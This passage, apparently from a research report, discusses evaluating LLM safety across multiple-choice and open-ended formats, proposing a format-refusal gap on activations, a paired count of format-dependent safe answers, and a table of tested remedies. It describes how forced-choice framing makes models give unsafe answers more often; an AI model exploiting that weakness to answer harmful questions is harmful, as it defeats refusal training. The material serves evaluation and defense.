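A checker could have the same weakness as the model it protects if its training examples were mostly plain requests. Developers could guard against this by also checking the question with its options removed, since safety training works best on open-ended questions. They would have to test any such check on multiple-choice questions before relying on it.

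### Testing both formats

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside any multiple-choice safety score. They also suggest measuring the format-refusal gap, the average difference between the two formats in how closely a model's activations point along the refusal direction. Their published figures imply a gap of about 0.08 on the questions that Llama usually refused. They leave the measure for future work because it still needs rules for choosing a layer and stating the uncertainty. It also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders couldn't calculate it for GPT-5 or Claude.

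Counting answers is simpler and works for any model. Suppose n harmful questions each appear in both formats. Let b be the number that get a safe answer only in open-ended form, and c the number that get a safe answer only under a forced choice. The forced choice then raises the unsafe rate by

(b − c) / n

With 100 questions, a rise of 20 points could mean that b is 20 and c is 0, or that b is 30 and c is 10, and the two overall rates can't show which. In the second case, either the format makes refusal more likely on some questions and less likely on others, or the model's answers are unstable. Repeating the test would help to distinguish these explanations. The same judge should score both formats, since Gringras's results show how much the scoring method can matter.

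A test of a remedy needs harmless questions in both formats too. The published results leave most of these combinations empty.

| Remedy | Harmful, forced choice | Harmful, open-ended | Harmless, multiple choice | Harmless, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal option | Six models | Doesn't apply | Not reported | Doesn't apply |
| Safety system prompt | GPT-4o | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
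| Training on refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported |
| Training on safe options | Not reported | Five models | Not reported | Not reported |

The number of questions matters as much as the range. If a remedy leaves no unsafe answers among n questions, the true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3/n. It takes about 300 questions to bring that upper limit down to 1%.
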